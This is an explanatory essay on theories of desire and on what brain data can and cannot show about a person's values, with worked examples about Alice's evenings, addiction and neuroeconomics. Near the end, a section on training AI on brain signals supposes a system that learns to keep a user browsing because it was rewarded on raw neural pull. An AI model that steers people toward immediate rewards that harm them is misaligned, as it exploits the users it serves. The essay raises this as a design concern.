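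In the learning equation, Arpaly and Schroeder associate desires with r, and specifically with whatever makes an event count as a reward, while Pober associates them with V, the brain's predictions. Suppose a delicious mouthful of frog legs is worth 1. Marge's brain predicted 0 and received 1, so the error was +1. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, she had wanted frog legs all along, because her brain was already set up to treat them as a reward. According to Pober, she began to want them only when her brain learned to expect reward from them.

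Pober's other character, Homer, is her opposite. He loved Milky Way bars as a child, and years later he buys one on a whim. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. His brain predicted a reward of 1 and received 0. The original theory implies that he hadn't wanted a Milky Way since childhood, while Pober's implies that he wanted one very much until he bit into it.

Most people would probably side with Pober about both cases, but he concedes that the original theory can account for them. Perhaps Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, and Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would still provide it. Both would then have been wrong about what they wanted, and Schroeder isn't surprised that people have desires they don't know about.

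Pober argues mainly from timing. Desires are supposed to make people try to get things, and trying comes before getting. The brain registers a reward only once it arrives, which is too late to cause the attempt, but it predicts the reward as soon as a sign of it appears. The argument is less decisive than it looks, because a cause needn't be the last step before its effect. The bars that Homer enjoyed as a boy trained the prediction that makes his mouth water now. Arpaly and Schroeder could agree that the prediction moves him to unwrap the bar, and still identify the desire with whatever made those early bars rewarding.

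The salt-starved rats also give the original theory some support. They ran to a lever that had only ever brought them disgusting water. If their brains were already set up to treat salt as a reward whenever their bodies lacked it, they wanted salt before they had ever enjoyed it. Pober can accept this only if a bodily need can raise the reward that a brain expects without new learning.

In 2022, Jeong's group challenged the basic idea that brains predict reward and learn from their errors. Pober leaves open which circuits do the predicting, but wrongly believes that nobody has challenged the idea itself. If Jeong's group is right that animals learn by looking backwards from rewards to their causes, that would weaken Arpaly and Schroeder's theory less than Pober's, because some events would still have to count as rewards, while predictions would have a smaller role.

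### Blame for addicted acts

Arpaly and Schroeder think we should praise or blame people according to the intrinsic desires behind their acts. Addiction is awkward for this view, since an addict appears to want a drug more than almost anything else. In one of their examples, retold in a review of their book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one parent leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine, and another does the same to watch a football match. We condemn both, but probably think slightly less badly of the first. But if that parent's craving for cocaine is an enormous desire, the theory seems to require us to think worse of her.

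Their answer relies on the gap between predicted and received reward. Addictive drugs flood the brain with dopamine, so it keeps predicting more reward than the drug delivers. Suppose the parent's brain predicts a reward of 8 from cocaine but receives only 2. For Arpaly and Schroeder, the strength of her desire is 2. The other 6 adds force to her behaviour but isn't part of what she wants, so it shouldn't count against her. Pober thinks the prediction is the desire, so on his view she wants cocaine at a strength of 8 and loses this excuse, although he allows that she may have others.

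The reviewer doubts the excuse even on Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory. A craving is just a strong desire taking up more and more attention as it goes unsatisfied, so there is no reason to think that an addict's cravings exceed her desire. Arpaly and Schroeder also attribute addictive behaviour partly to habit. But the best way to stop someone's tic is to point it out, whereas addicts know what they are doing and carry on. People also don't think better of cruelty because it has become habitual.

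The reviewer thinks a more promising excuse is that the addict's desire is strong enough to overwhelm her self-control. How much that excuses her depends on how much control she has left. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, point out that people have little control over what they perceive but can still control how they act on it. They think the same may be true of the dopamine system. Self-control seems a better thing to argue about than the definition of desire. Pober and his opponents can agree on how hard the drug drove the parent and how little she got from it, and it would be strange if her guilt depended on which of the two they called her desire.

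### Desire as pleasure

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers summarises part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, which starts from how people make decisions. When Alice considers spending Saturday at her desk, she imagines it, and networks in her brain respond to the imagined scene with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. That response becomes part of how she represents the day. On this view, to desire something is to represent it as pleasant.

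Carruthers rejects the more common view that pleasure is a kind of desire, such as a desire for an experience to continue. People are pleased to finish a tedious job, but they don't want to keep finishing it or to start another like it. He thinks pleasure carries information about adaptive value, which is roughly how much something helps a creature survive and reproduce. A desire can therefore be correct or mistaken, as a belief can.

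Philosophers usually deny that desires can be false. If it rains in Boston tomorrow, a belief today that it will be sunny is false, but a wish for sun is only unfulfilled. Arpaly and Schroeder reject theories like Pober's because predictions can be false and, they think, desires can't. Pober replies that the belief and the wish may represent the same sunny day and differ only in what we should do with them. We should correct the belief when it rains, but if we had a machine that controlled the weather, the wish would be a reason to switch it on. Carruthers goes further and holds that the desire itself can misrepresent its object.

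That fits Homer, whose watering mouth does look like a kind of error, but it fits Alice less well. If writing novels does nothing for survival or reproduction, then on this view her delight at the thought of it misrepresents its value, but few people would see that as a reason for her to want it less.

Smithies also explains desire by pleasure, but he requires pleasure that a person can feel. In his view, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it, or displeasure when you imagine its absence. Strawson had suggested something similar, except that the pleasure came from believing that you had what you wanted. Smithies objects with the case of Charlotte, who once enjoyed watching an obscure sport and wants to see it again. The idea appeals to her only because she doesn't know whether she ever will, and she would lose interest as soon as she believed she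 would. But while she is unsure, she wants to see it and the thought of it pleases her.

The pleasure has to be in the thing imagined, not in the act of imagining it. People enjoy picturing scenes from horror films without wanting to live through them. Smithies accepts that someone who enjoys the fantasy of leaving work and family to live alone in the woods has some desire to go, though a much weaker one than the desire to stay.

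Smithies makes a larger concession about duty. A man might do his duty because he believes it is right, yet feel no pleasure at the thought of doing it or displeasure at the thought of failing. Smithies concludes that the man has no desire to do his duty. People do sometimes talk that way ("I don't want to go, but I must"). But accepting this conclusion means giving up the idea, which many philosophers find obvious, that some desire motivates everything a person does on purpose.

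### Three hard cases

The theories differ most over cases in which some of the usual signs of desire are present and others are absent. The first column below covers the rats that climbed a barrier to reach a rod that shocked them, and the last covers a dying mother who wants her son to finish medical school.

| Theory | The rats and the rod | A desire nobody feels | The mother |
|---|---|---|---|
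| Action | They desire to touch it | Possible | She desires it if she would act on it |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | Probably no desire | The normal case | She desires it if the thought of it acts as a reward |
| Pober | A desire, if their brains overpredict reward | Possible | Hard to explain |
| Carruthers | An urge or a goal, without the pleasure | Possible | She desires it |
| Smithies | Probably no desire | Only if something blocks the feeling | She desires it |

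On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the rats desired to touch the rod only if touching it worked as a reward. The rats lost interest once the laser was off, which suggests that it didn't. Pober can count the attraction as a desire by treating "wanting" as an inflated prediction of reward. He acknowledges that this is his own translation of Berridge's findings and that Berridge interprets them differently. If "wanting" can grow while the prediction stays the same, Pober's theory doesn't cover that case.

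Carruthers once argued in an unpublished paper, *Liking versus Wanting*, that "wantings" of this kind are really goals or intentions. His 2025 account also includes an automatic urge to act, which is part of a desire but affects decisions only indirectly, through the unpleasantness of resisting it. Smithies discusses other rats, which will eat food that seems to disgust them if experimenters raise their dopamine. He thinks they are in Radioman's position, driven to do something they don't desire to do. He admits that they would have a desire if they felt pleasure at the prospect of the food. Alice can say whether the thought of an evening on her discussion site pleases her, but nobody can check this in a rat, so these experiments can't really count for or against him.

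The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates unconscious desire with a man who would like a new inkstand and clumsily breaks his old one, without ever having thought or felt anything about wanting another. Under the action theory, this can count as a desire if, at some level, he believed that breaking it would get him a new one. Carruthers can also count it as a desire, because he thinks pleasure needn't be conscious. For example, the gut sends signals about sugar and fat that the brain treats as rewarding without the eater noticing. Smithies would have to suppose that the man is disposed to enjoy the thought of a new inkstand but that something, such as repression, stops him from feeling it. Smithies says the same of a depressed woman who wants to keep watching a game and feels nothing when she gets her way. That is reasonable in her case, but it is often hard to tell whether a feeling was blocked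 or never there.

Schroeder's theory has the opposite problem, because it makes every desire unconscious. Leonard Katz, reviewing *Three Faces of Desire* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2005, noticed that on this theory even a hungry child wants a bread roll only as a means to a certain level of blood sugar, which she wants for its own sake. Katz objects that this confuses what the child wants with what her body needs. He seems right, since a child who had never heard of blood sugar would still know that she wanted the roll.

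The dying mother will never see her son graduate. Her desire that he graduate is still consistent with the action theory as long as she would help him if she could, such as by leaving him money for the fees. But suppose she wants him to succeed without any help from her. Nothing she did could bring that about. Defenders of the theory can call this a wish and not a desire, or insist that she is still disposed to act in some way, even though a sensible person never would.

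The reward theory can allow that a woman wants her son to graduate after her death, even though she will receive no reward when he does. It requires only that representing his success should help to produce the learning signal while she is alive, as news of a good exam result might. False news would have the same effect, yet she doesn't just want somebody to tell her that he will graduate. Schroeder can reply that she wants her son to graduate because the signal is produced by a representation of him graduating, not of her being told. Pober has more difficulty, because the system he describes predicts the reward that a creature will itself receive in the very near future, and she won't be alive to receive any reward from the graduation. He might say that her brain predicts the small rewards of hearing good news, but then she seems to want the news.

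The pleasure theories explain this case best. The mother imagines the ceremony and the thought pleases her, whether or not she will be there. Even the standard of adaptive value makes sense here, since her son's success can help pass on her genes after she dies. It would make less sense if she wanted strangers to admire her poems in a hundred years.

### Changing the subject

Schroeder's theory implies that a creature that cannot move or feel could still have desires, provided it can represent things and learn from rewards in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this hard to swallow, because nobody learns what desire is by studying reward. Perhaps Schroeder has discovered something about learning and mistakenly called it desire.

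In *Is "desire" a natural kind term?* (2005), the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, blogging as Neil the Ethical Werewolf, uses two imaginary species to argue against Schroeder's theory of desire. The Unconditionable are born knowing everything we have to learn, and rewards can't change their habits. They still pursue things, feel frustrated when they fail and rejoice when they succeed. The Creatures of Habit have reward systems like ours, but they only twitch. If a twitch happens to come before something their brains treat as a reward, they twitch that way more often. They never act to get the reward, even when they know how. On Schroeder's theory, the Creatures of Habit have desires and the Unconditionable don't. Sinhababu thinks it is plainly the other way round, and concludes that causing action and pleasure is part of what desire is.

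One reply is that such intuitions are worthless. In *Which actions?*, Carruthers calls philosophers' reliance on common sense, introspection and imaginary cases "bankrupt" and thinks anyone who wants to understand the mind has to study the science.

Carruthers gives the example of a professional tennis player who starts to return a serve before consciously seeing where the ball is going. Afterwards, the player says that he saw the spin and decided to play down the line. Carruthers argues that people explain habits and flashes of fear in the same way.

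The tennis player's case is a good reason to distrust common sense about how minds work, because experiments can show that his account of the timing is false. But no experiment could show that the Creatures of Habit want things, since people already agree about what happens in their brains and disagree about what the word "desire" refers to. Chemists could correct people about water because people had used the word to mean the stuff in rivers, whatever it was. It is much less clear that people use "desire" to mean whatever in the brain causes our actions.

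Even if they do mean that, the word may not pick out a single thing. The reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* suggests that some desires come from reward learning and others from judgements about what would be best, which might explain why self-control can help us act on only some of them. The evidence that "wanting", "liking" and planning can occur separately also suggests that desire is more than one thing. On Pober's method, "desire" would then turn out, like "jade", to name more than one kind of thing.

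Goldman (2017), in *What desires are, and are not*, denies that the concept of desire needs neuroscience to rescue it. He treats desire as a cluster of features that together make a clear case, though none is necessary or sufficient. On this view, Radioman has only one of the features, and the shock-seeking rats have few more. Alice has nearly all the features of wanting to be a writer, but she doesn't write. A brain scan could add detail to that description without revealing a further fact about whether she really wants to be one.

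## What brain data can and cannot reveal about values

A friend who wants to help Alice needs to know whether she would be better off writing in the evenings or browsing the discussion site, but he doesn't have to settle what a desire is. He can ask her, watch what she does or, if she agrees, look at a scan of her brain. The scan is by far the most expensive option, so it is worth having only if he can learn something from it that he can't learn from her words and actions.

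### One set of actions, opposite goals

Suppose the friend relies only on what Alice does. To explain her behavior, he needs an idea of both what she wants and how well she acts on it. If she browses every evening, she may want to browse and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want to write and be very bad at acting on that desire.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is completely general. It describes a person by a reward function R, for what she wants, and a "planner" p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her good sense, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. So even an observer who could predict everything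 Alice would ever do couldn't rule out any hypothesis about what she wants.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To browse | Takes the option she wants most | Browses |
| Not to browse | Takes the option she wants least | Browses |
| Nothing | Browses, whatever she wants | Browses |

Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. On that measure, every sensible explanation of a person has an opposite that is almost as simple. Take any p and R that fit her behaviour, and reverse the sign of every number in R. Then build a new planner, −p, that reverses the signs back before it starts planning:

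−p(−R) = p(R)

The two reversals add only a little to the program and leave the behaviour identical. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish a mother who loves her children from one who hates them but is systematically terrible at harming them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that absurd explanations like the last one in the table are simpler than the truth. A sensible account of Alice has to describe her biases in detail, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation "She wants nothing and does what she does" requires no such detail. This argument is informal and depends on which programming language one uses to measure an explanation's length. The argument about opposite goals is harder to dismiss, because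 it requires only a language in which reversing a sign takes little code.

People work out each other's motives all the time. In *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, Armstrong imagines a woman deciding whether to stay in a hand of poker. If she stays in, she may want the money and expect to win, or she may be attracted to her opponent, want to please him by losing, and expect to lose. Her decision fits both explanations, but her friends would soon learn which was true from what she confided to them or how she reacted when he flirted.

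Armstrong accepts this in *Figuring out what Alice wants* (its Alice is the poker player, not the writer). But he points out that her friends have to assume she is like other people. They assume, for instance, that people are mostly honest with close friends and that drinking makes people choose badly. They can't learn all such assumptions by watching behaviour, because they need some of them to interpret it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Most people share them, which is why Armstrong describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

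The theorem therefore gives Alice's friend no reason to suspect that she secretly hates everything she pursues. His problem is that even if he makes all the usual assumptions, several explanations of her evenings remain possible.

### Two explanations of Alice's evenings

Suppose Alice writes on 20% of evenings and browses on the rest. In Model A, writing is worth more to her than browsing, but habit adds to the pull of the site. In Model B, she simply prefers browsing. A standard rule turns the pull of each option into a probability:

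chance of writing = 1 / (1 + e^(pull of browsing − pull of writing))

Here e is about 2.718. Equal pulls give a 50% chance, and the chance of writing falls as the site's advantage grows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of writing | 5 | 2 |
| Worth of browsing | 3 | 3.4 |
| Added to browsing by habit | 3.4 | 0 |
| Pull of writing minus pull of browsing | 5 − 6.4 = −1.4 | 2 − 3.4 = −1.4 |
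| Chance of writing | 20% | 20% |

Changing her circumstances might separate the two models, though counting her evenings for another ten years wouldn't. The friend could lend her a cottage for a month, where nothing would remind her of her usual routine. If the habit disappears there, Model A predicts that she will write on 88% of evenings, while Model B still predicts 20%. He should try this before he pays for a scanner. But the test works only if the cottage removes the habit and changes nothing else. She might write more because the place is quiet, or reach for her phone as she does at home.

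Suppose neuroscientists had a brain signal that reliably rose with what an option was worth to her before habit added anything. Model A implies a stronger signal for writing, and Model B a stronger one for browsing, so a single good measurement could decide between them. Zhu (2026), a student at University College London, makes this point more generally in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*. When two models predict the same choices, brain data can distinguish between them only if they imply different brain signals to go with those choices.

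The precision the friend needs depends on which models he is comparing. To choose between Models A and B, he only has to know which option produces the stronger response. In a third model, C, writing is worth 3, browsing is worth 3.5 and habit adds 0.9 to the pull of browsing. The difference in pull is again −1.4, and browsing produces the stronger signal, as in Model B. To tell B from C, he would have to know whether browsing is worth 1.4 more than writing or only 0.5 more. He would therefore have to calibrate the size of the signal, perhaps by recording it during other choices in which habit plays no part.

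Camerer's *The case for mindful economics* describes an experiment in which one player knew something that another didn't and could profit by misleading him. Inexperienced players tend to be more honest in such games than economic theory predicts. They may feel guilty about lying, or they may find it hard to work out how much to lie. Their messages fit both explanations, so the experimenters tracked players' eyes and measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. Players who feel guilty should look at what the other player stands to lose. If their pupils widen but they look only briefly at the other player's winnings, difficulty is the better explanation. Camerer and his colleagues tentatively favoured difficulty.

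Nobody has a comparable signal for what writing is worth to Alice before habit has any influence. Some neuroscientists doubt that brains usually store such values at all. When Daw and his colleagues scanned people playing their two-step game, the prediction-error signal in the striatum already reflected both planning and habit.

### Whether the habit counts

Suppose somebody finds the right signal and it favours Model A. Two of Alice's friends could accept the result and still disagree about whether to give her software that blocks the site, if it would lead her to write every evening. One thinks the habit is a fault in her decision-making, so browsing is worth 3 to her. The other thinks the comfort of a familiar routine is part of what she values about her evenings, so browsing is worth 6.4.

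| How the friend treats the habit | Average evening now | Evening with the site blocked |
|---|---|---|
| As an error | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 | 5 |
| As part of what she values | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 6.4 = 6.1 | 5 |

One friend thinks the software makes her better off, and the other thinks it makes her worse off. They disagree about the welfare criterion, the standard for when a person is better or worse off. Another scan wouldn't settle this, because they already agree about how her brain produces her choices. Zhu shows formally that the welfare criterion plays no part in producing choices or brain signals, so neither kind of data can identify it.

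One might hope that detailed enough brain data would show which parts of the process are errors. Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* explores a version of this idea by comparing poker programs that act alike. Suppose a program's cards suggest a 90% chance of winning, but its opponent's confident manner suggests only 20%. One program bases its estimate on the cards and stays in when the estimate is above 50%. Another bases its estimate on the opponent's manner and stays in when the estimate is *below* 50%. Both stay in, but anyone who can read the code would describe the first as trying to win and the second as trying to lose.

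Even reading the code takes some interpretation. The number based on the opponent's manner might not measure what it appears to, since a program could treat a confident opponent as a bluffer. Armstrong's answer is that if the program corrects the number in the right direction each time the opponent reveals his cards, it is reasonable to treat it as an estimate of who is winning. He suggests that brain scans could one day help us understand people in some of the ways that reading the code helps us understand programs.

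For people, Armstrong proposes looking for the mental models they use to think about a situation, and for the parts of those models that they mark as better or worse. This avoids the impossibility theorem because it uses more than behaviour. But he acknowledges that it depends on a further normative assumption, that these marks correspond to what the person really prefers. A commenter on his work raised some difficult cases. When Alice imagines how Bob would feel about losing his job, her brain contains a mark that means "bad for Bob", and someone has to decide that it isn't one of her own preferences. Someone also has to decide whether reflexes express values.

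Armstrong replied that he didn't think reflexes did, although a person's attitude to her own reflexes might. If we treat Alice's habit the same way, the extra 3.4 doesn't count unless she approves of it. Many people would find that reasonable, but it is a judgement about which parts of a person should count, and Armstrong didn't derive it from brain data.

### Mindless and mindful economics

Economists were arguing about much the same problem in the 2000s, when neuroeconomics, the study of the brain processes behind economic choices, was new. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer attacked the field in 2008 in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. *The idea of neuroeconomics*, a set of slides on their argument, makes two main points. First, economic models contain no assumptions about the brain, so discoveries about the brain can't refute them. A model of what shoppers buy when prices rise would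 be just as accurate if some other mechanism produced their choices. Second, economists define welfare in terms of choice, and evidence can't disprove a definition. Someone could only replace it with another, and according to the slides neuroeconomics doesn't offer one.

The point about welfare is partly right and agrees with Zhu's, but it doesn't make brain data irrelevant. Suppose we instead define being better off as having what you would choose if you understood your options. Whether someone understood her options is a question of fact, and brain data could help answer it.

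Gul and Pesendorfer also complained that neuroeconomists had no example of using a brain scan to measure a parameter that economists use to describe how people choose. Camerer answers with a study of ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets with unknown odds. People who disliked such bets less also showed less activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. The researchers extended that trend to zero activity and predicted that patients with damage to the region would choose as if their ambiguity parameter were 0.85. The patients' actual choices gave 0.82. This answers the complaint, although one close match doesn't establish a method.

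The two sides also disagree about mistakes. American visitors to London often look the wrong way before crossing the road. Gul and Pesendorfer think standard economics can describe this by saying that the strategy of crossing only when no car is coming isn't available to them. Camerer objects that nothing prevents the visitors from turning their heads. Psychologists would say that the visitors have to override a well-practised response. This explains why people get better with practice and worse when they are tired or distracted, which Gul and Pesendorfer's description doesn't. The example also shows why a definition of welfare based purely on choice is hard to accept, since a visitor who steps in front of a bus hasn't shown that they want to be hit.

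Camerer says little about how to decide which choices are mistakes, except that economists should preferably judge them by the person's other choices. *How mindless is standard economics really?* makes a different criticism of Gul and Pesendorfer, arguing that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because some of its content can't be revealed by any procedure for offering people choices.

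In *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, Bernheim (2008) takes a position between the two sides. He rejects measuring a person's welfare directly from her brain. Researchers would first have to find the regions that register well-being, which they can do only by checking which activity correlates with people's choices or reports of happiness. If the brain measure later disagreed with both, they would have no independent reason to trust it. They would also have to be sure they hadn't missed a region, and they would probably capture physical sensations better than abstract emotions. They would then need a rule for adding up signals from different regions and times, and the brain may not contain one.

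Adding brain scans to happiness surveys doesn't solve the problem. Bernheim shows that any set of survey answers and brain signals fits any ranking of how well off people are, unless researchers assume something about how the answers depend on well-being. This is another form of Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty. He also imagines a malevolent ruler who exploits everyone while secretly attaching them to machines that reproduce the brain activity of a delightful life. Most people find this horrifying, which suggests that they care about more than what happens in their brains. If someone chose A over B however the choice was presented, but a brain measure ranked B higher, Bernheim would trust her choice.

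He does think brain data can help us decide which choices to trust when they conflict. Suppose a man picks A when someone describes the options aloud, and B when part of the description is in writing. If a scan shows damage to the parts of his brain that process vision, we should follow his choice of A, because he probably couldn't read the written part. The scan is evidence that one of his choices was badly informed, not a measure of his welfare, and most people already think that badly informed choices are a poor guide to what someone wants.

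That could apply to Alice. If she opened the site because she expected interesting replies, and evidence showed that her brain consistently overestimated how interesting they would be, her friends would have some reason to discount those evenings as evidence of what she values. They would have less reason if she knew how dull the replies usually were and opened the site anyway.

### Addiction as a test case

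Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already applied this idea to addiction in 2004. In the standard theory of dopamine, learning stops once a reward is fully expected. But addictive drugs act directly on the brain activity that signals a surprise. Suppose each dose produces a prediction error of at least 1, however well the person predicts its effects, and the learning rate is 0.1. Her estimate of the drug's reward then rises by at least 0.1 with every dose and never levels off. As a result, a cue associated with the drug triggers an exaggerated forecast of reward.

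Bernheim and Rangel consider a recovering alcoholic who drinks whenever he is with other drinkers, but when he is alone would gladly commit himself not to drink in their company. They side with the choice he makes alone, because being with drinkers triggers a forecast that alcohol has distorted. They liken his choice to drink to one made by someone who has been given false information.

Brain research on addiction could inform judgements about welfare without measuring it, but this example depends heavily on one disputed theory. If Robinson and Berridge are right that drugs sensitise "wanting", a drinker could correctly expect little pleasure from a drink and still feel a strong urge to have it. He wouldn't be misinformed, so Bernheim's reason for setting aside his choice would no longer apply. We might still favour what he wants when sober, but we would need a different argument, perhaps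 that people shouldn't be controlled by urges they reject.

Some economists have defended the opposite view, that addicts are making no mistake. In the theory of rational addiction, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, a smoker considers the future consequences and follows a consistent plan. According to Zhu, a rational smoker and one whose choices are triggered by cues could start smoking in the same way, respond identically to expected price rises and express the same wish to stop. The two accounts imply different prediction errors, so brain data could in principle distinguish them.

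Behaviour may reveal more about people's values than Zhu allows. Bernheim's alcoholic wants to limit his future choices, but someone following a consistent plan usually gains nothing by removing his own options. If many smokers would pay to make cigarettes unavailable to them, that would count against the usual rational account, even without brain data.

Zhu sets out four conditions for drawing conclusions about welfare from brain data and tests them on the United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts sales by date of birth so that a generation can never legally buy tobacco.

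1. The signal must measure what researchers take it to measure. Smokers' brains respond reliably to pictures of smoking, but that doesn't show what their brains compute when they decide to buy cigarettes.
2. The data must be able to separate the rival models. Existing studies of adolescents can't yet do this, partly because they don't share a common task.
3. Researchers must state and defend their welfare criterion. The government judged the law mainly by its effects on health, and valued each year of life in full health at £70,000.
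4. The use of the evidence must be acceptable in practice. A shop can check a date of birth, but a law that classified customers by their brain activity would raise obvious problems of privacy and fairness.

The government's case for the law used no brain measurements, and its impact assessment cited only one review of neuroscience, in a footnote. Zhu concludes that brain evidence could have strengthened the case on the first two points but not on the others. Better evidence might have shown that teenage smokers are responding to cues rather than carrying out a plan, but not that their health should count for more than their wish to smoke.

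Zhu also identifies cases in which brain data would add nothing even to the factual part of the argument. To set a tax on sugary drinks, for example, a government needs to know how much the relevant bias changes what people buy. If it can estimate that from their purchases, a brain scan won't change the tax. Zhu's conditions are sensible, but nobody has yet used them to check a body of published research, and two analysts could apply them differently.

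### What an active region shows

In 2011 the marketing consultant Martin Lindstrom wrote in the *New York Times* that people literally love their iPhones. His evidence was that when people saw or heard one ringing, activity increased in the insula, a brain region he associated with love. More than 40 neuroscientists signed a reply pointing out that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies, and more often in connection with negative emotions.

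Lindstrom's mistake is known as reverse inference. Even if a mental state usually activates a brain region, activity in that region doesn't show that a person is in that state, because other states may activate it too. How strong this evidence is depends on how selective the region is. Suppose a region is active in 80% of scans in which people want what they see, and in 40% of scans in which they don't. If we start out thinking there's a 50% chance that Alice wants the thing on the screen, activity in the region raises the probability only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. If the region were active in just 5% of the other scans, the probability would be 94%.

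Real brain regions are often active during many kinds of task. In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack used a database of imaging studies to test Broca's area, which most textbooks associate with language. He found that activity there raised the probability that a task involved language from 50% to only 69%. Attention and surprise can also activate regions associated with reward. If the scan of Alice imagining her finished book showed strong activity in her nucleus accumbens, it would be weak evidence that she wanted to write it.

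Reverse inference is sometimes useful, as the 94% example shows. Researchers can also improve on it by training a program on detailed patterns of activity across many regions and testing its predictions on new scans. They then know how often it is right, at least for people and tasks like those they tested. To identify desires, though, they still have to train the program on what people said or chose.

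### Predicting choices without offering them

Bernheim also sees a possible use for brain scans when people can't choose at all. For example, people don't get to buy the prevention of an oil spill, so researchers can't infer from purchases how much it is worth to them. Their answers to hypothetical questions also vary with how researchers ask them. Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel therefore proposed recording how people's brains respond when they merely consider various outcomes, and using those responses to predict what they would choose if they could.

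In 2014 they and Alec Smith published a first test. They recorded participants' brain activity as the participants looked at foods without choosing between them, then used it to predict their later choices. The method worked better than chance for foods and for groups of people that it hadn't been trained on. This shows that brain activity carries some information about preferences even when people aren't choosing. The researchers could check their predictions because people could choose between the foods. No one can check a prediction about an oil spill that way, so applying the method to one requires assuming that the link between brain activity and choice stays the same.

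Bernheim compares relying on that assumption to predicting what a computer will do from part of its code. With the whole program, we could predict what it would do in any situation, but if we have only the routines it uses for familiar problems, we can't be sure it will use the same ones for a new problem. Alice has never lived as a full-time writer, so a prediction about whether she would want to remain one could be wrong for the same reason.

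Brain data seem to add little to what people can say about their preferences for ordinary goods. Camerer describes a 2007 study by Brian Knutson and colleagues in which brain activity helped predict what people would buy, but only modestly improved on predictions from their own statements about how much they liked the goods and valued them.

Researchers have made faster progress in decoding words. By 2025 they could reconstruct some of the speech that people imagined, tried to produce or said silently to themselves. This matters greatly to people who can't speak. As evidence about values, though, Alice's inner speech would be more of her own testimony. It might be franker than what she tells her friends, but she can be just as wrong about her reasons when she talks to herself.

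### Training AI on brain signals

Most chatbots learn what people prefer partly from ratings. People compare answers, and developers train the chatbot to produce the kind that raters prefer. In a theoretical paper, *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes adding brain recordings to this training. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, argues that writing, speech and ratings contain only a small part of what goes on in people's brains, so recordings might help AI systems learn how people see, reason and value things.

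Some of this has a basis in experiments. Donoso cites research in which brain recordings improved image-recognition programs, and a 2010 study that used people's brain signals to teach a robot how to move. These are narrow tasks with known answers, so researchers could check whether the recordings helped. Even then, mistakes are easy to make. In one of the image studies Donoso cites, Concetto Spampinato and colleagues showed people all the pictures of each kind in a single block. In 2020 Ren Li and colleagues found that a program could succeed in such an experiment by detecting when a recording was made, without learning anything about how the brain responds to the pictures.

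The proposals about values are still unproven. Donoso suggests using brain signals in place of some ratings, and using recordings of people reasoning to teach a system to reason. Because recordings are scarce and expensive, developers would save them for the most valuable steps in training. Donoso acknowledges that researchers have hardly explored this approach for higher mental functions. No experiment yet shows that the approach would make a general-purpose system serve people's values better.

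Brains may well contain information about values that people never express, but developers would still have to decide which signals to reward. If Model A is right and they trained a system on the total pull of each option, the site would score 6.4 and writing 5, and the system would learn to keep Alice browsing. If they trained it on each option's worth before habit, writing would score 5 and the site 3. Zhu similarly warns that systems designed to maximise activity in the striatum could steer people towards immediate rewards that are bad for them later.

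Ratings have this problem too, because people may give high ratings to things that do them no good. But a rating at least lets Alice object. She can give an evening's recommendations a low score because she wishes she had spent the time writing, even if she enjoyed them all. A system trained on her brain's response to the recommendations would miss that objection unless its developers had decided to look for it.

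## Which wants should count as a person's values

Suppose neuroscientists could tell Alice's friend which events her brain treats as rewards, how strongly the discussion site attracts her, how much pleasure she gets from a good paragraph, and what she is planning. These findings may conflict, and, as Zhu showed, none of them includes a standard for choosing between them. To act on Alice's values, the friend needs a reason to count some of her wants and disregard others.

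### Invading Moldova

Early readers of Muehlhauser's 2011 argument doubted that a brain scan could supply such a reason. One of them imagined that aliens had put something like mind-control lasers in his brain, so that many of his seemingly random actions subtly promoted an invasion of Moldova. He couldn't detect this aim by introspection, and a future with such an invasion would appeal to him no more than any other. A good enough scan would reveal the aim, but it wouldn't give him any reason to invade. When people decide what to do, they think about what seems right or worth doing, rather than checking what they are already disposed to do and giving that precedence.

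The best reply is that the man can learn from the scan without having to obey it. He would be very glad to learn about the lasers, because he could then ask someone to switch them off. The example gets harder if we replace the aliens with evolution, as another reader suggested. Parents love their children because of evolution, which did not select for anyone's happiness. If an outside cause were enough to disqualify a want, that love would be disqualified too. The Moldova aim seems not to count because the man finds nothing worthwhile in it even when he thinks about it carefully.

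Another reader asked what "really" means if the scanner technician can tell people what they really want when what the technician says matches neither their words nor their actions. The same reader found it odd that Muehlhauser proposed digging for people's most primitive wants and then refining them through reflection.

A defender of Muehlhauser can answer that what a person "really" wants is what she would want if she understood herself and her options better, and that a scan might help her do so. She also needs to know what she wants now in order to reflect on it, and people's descriptions of what they want leave most of it out. For example, nobody describing a perfect world would think to mention that Moldova should be left in peace. Behaviour doesn't reveal everything a person wants either. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of someone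 who values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had the chance to show it by, say, running away from one. These points give some support to scanning, but in both examples it would be much easier to ask the person than to scan him.

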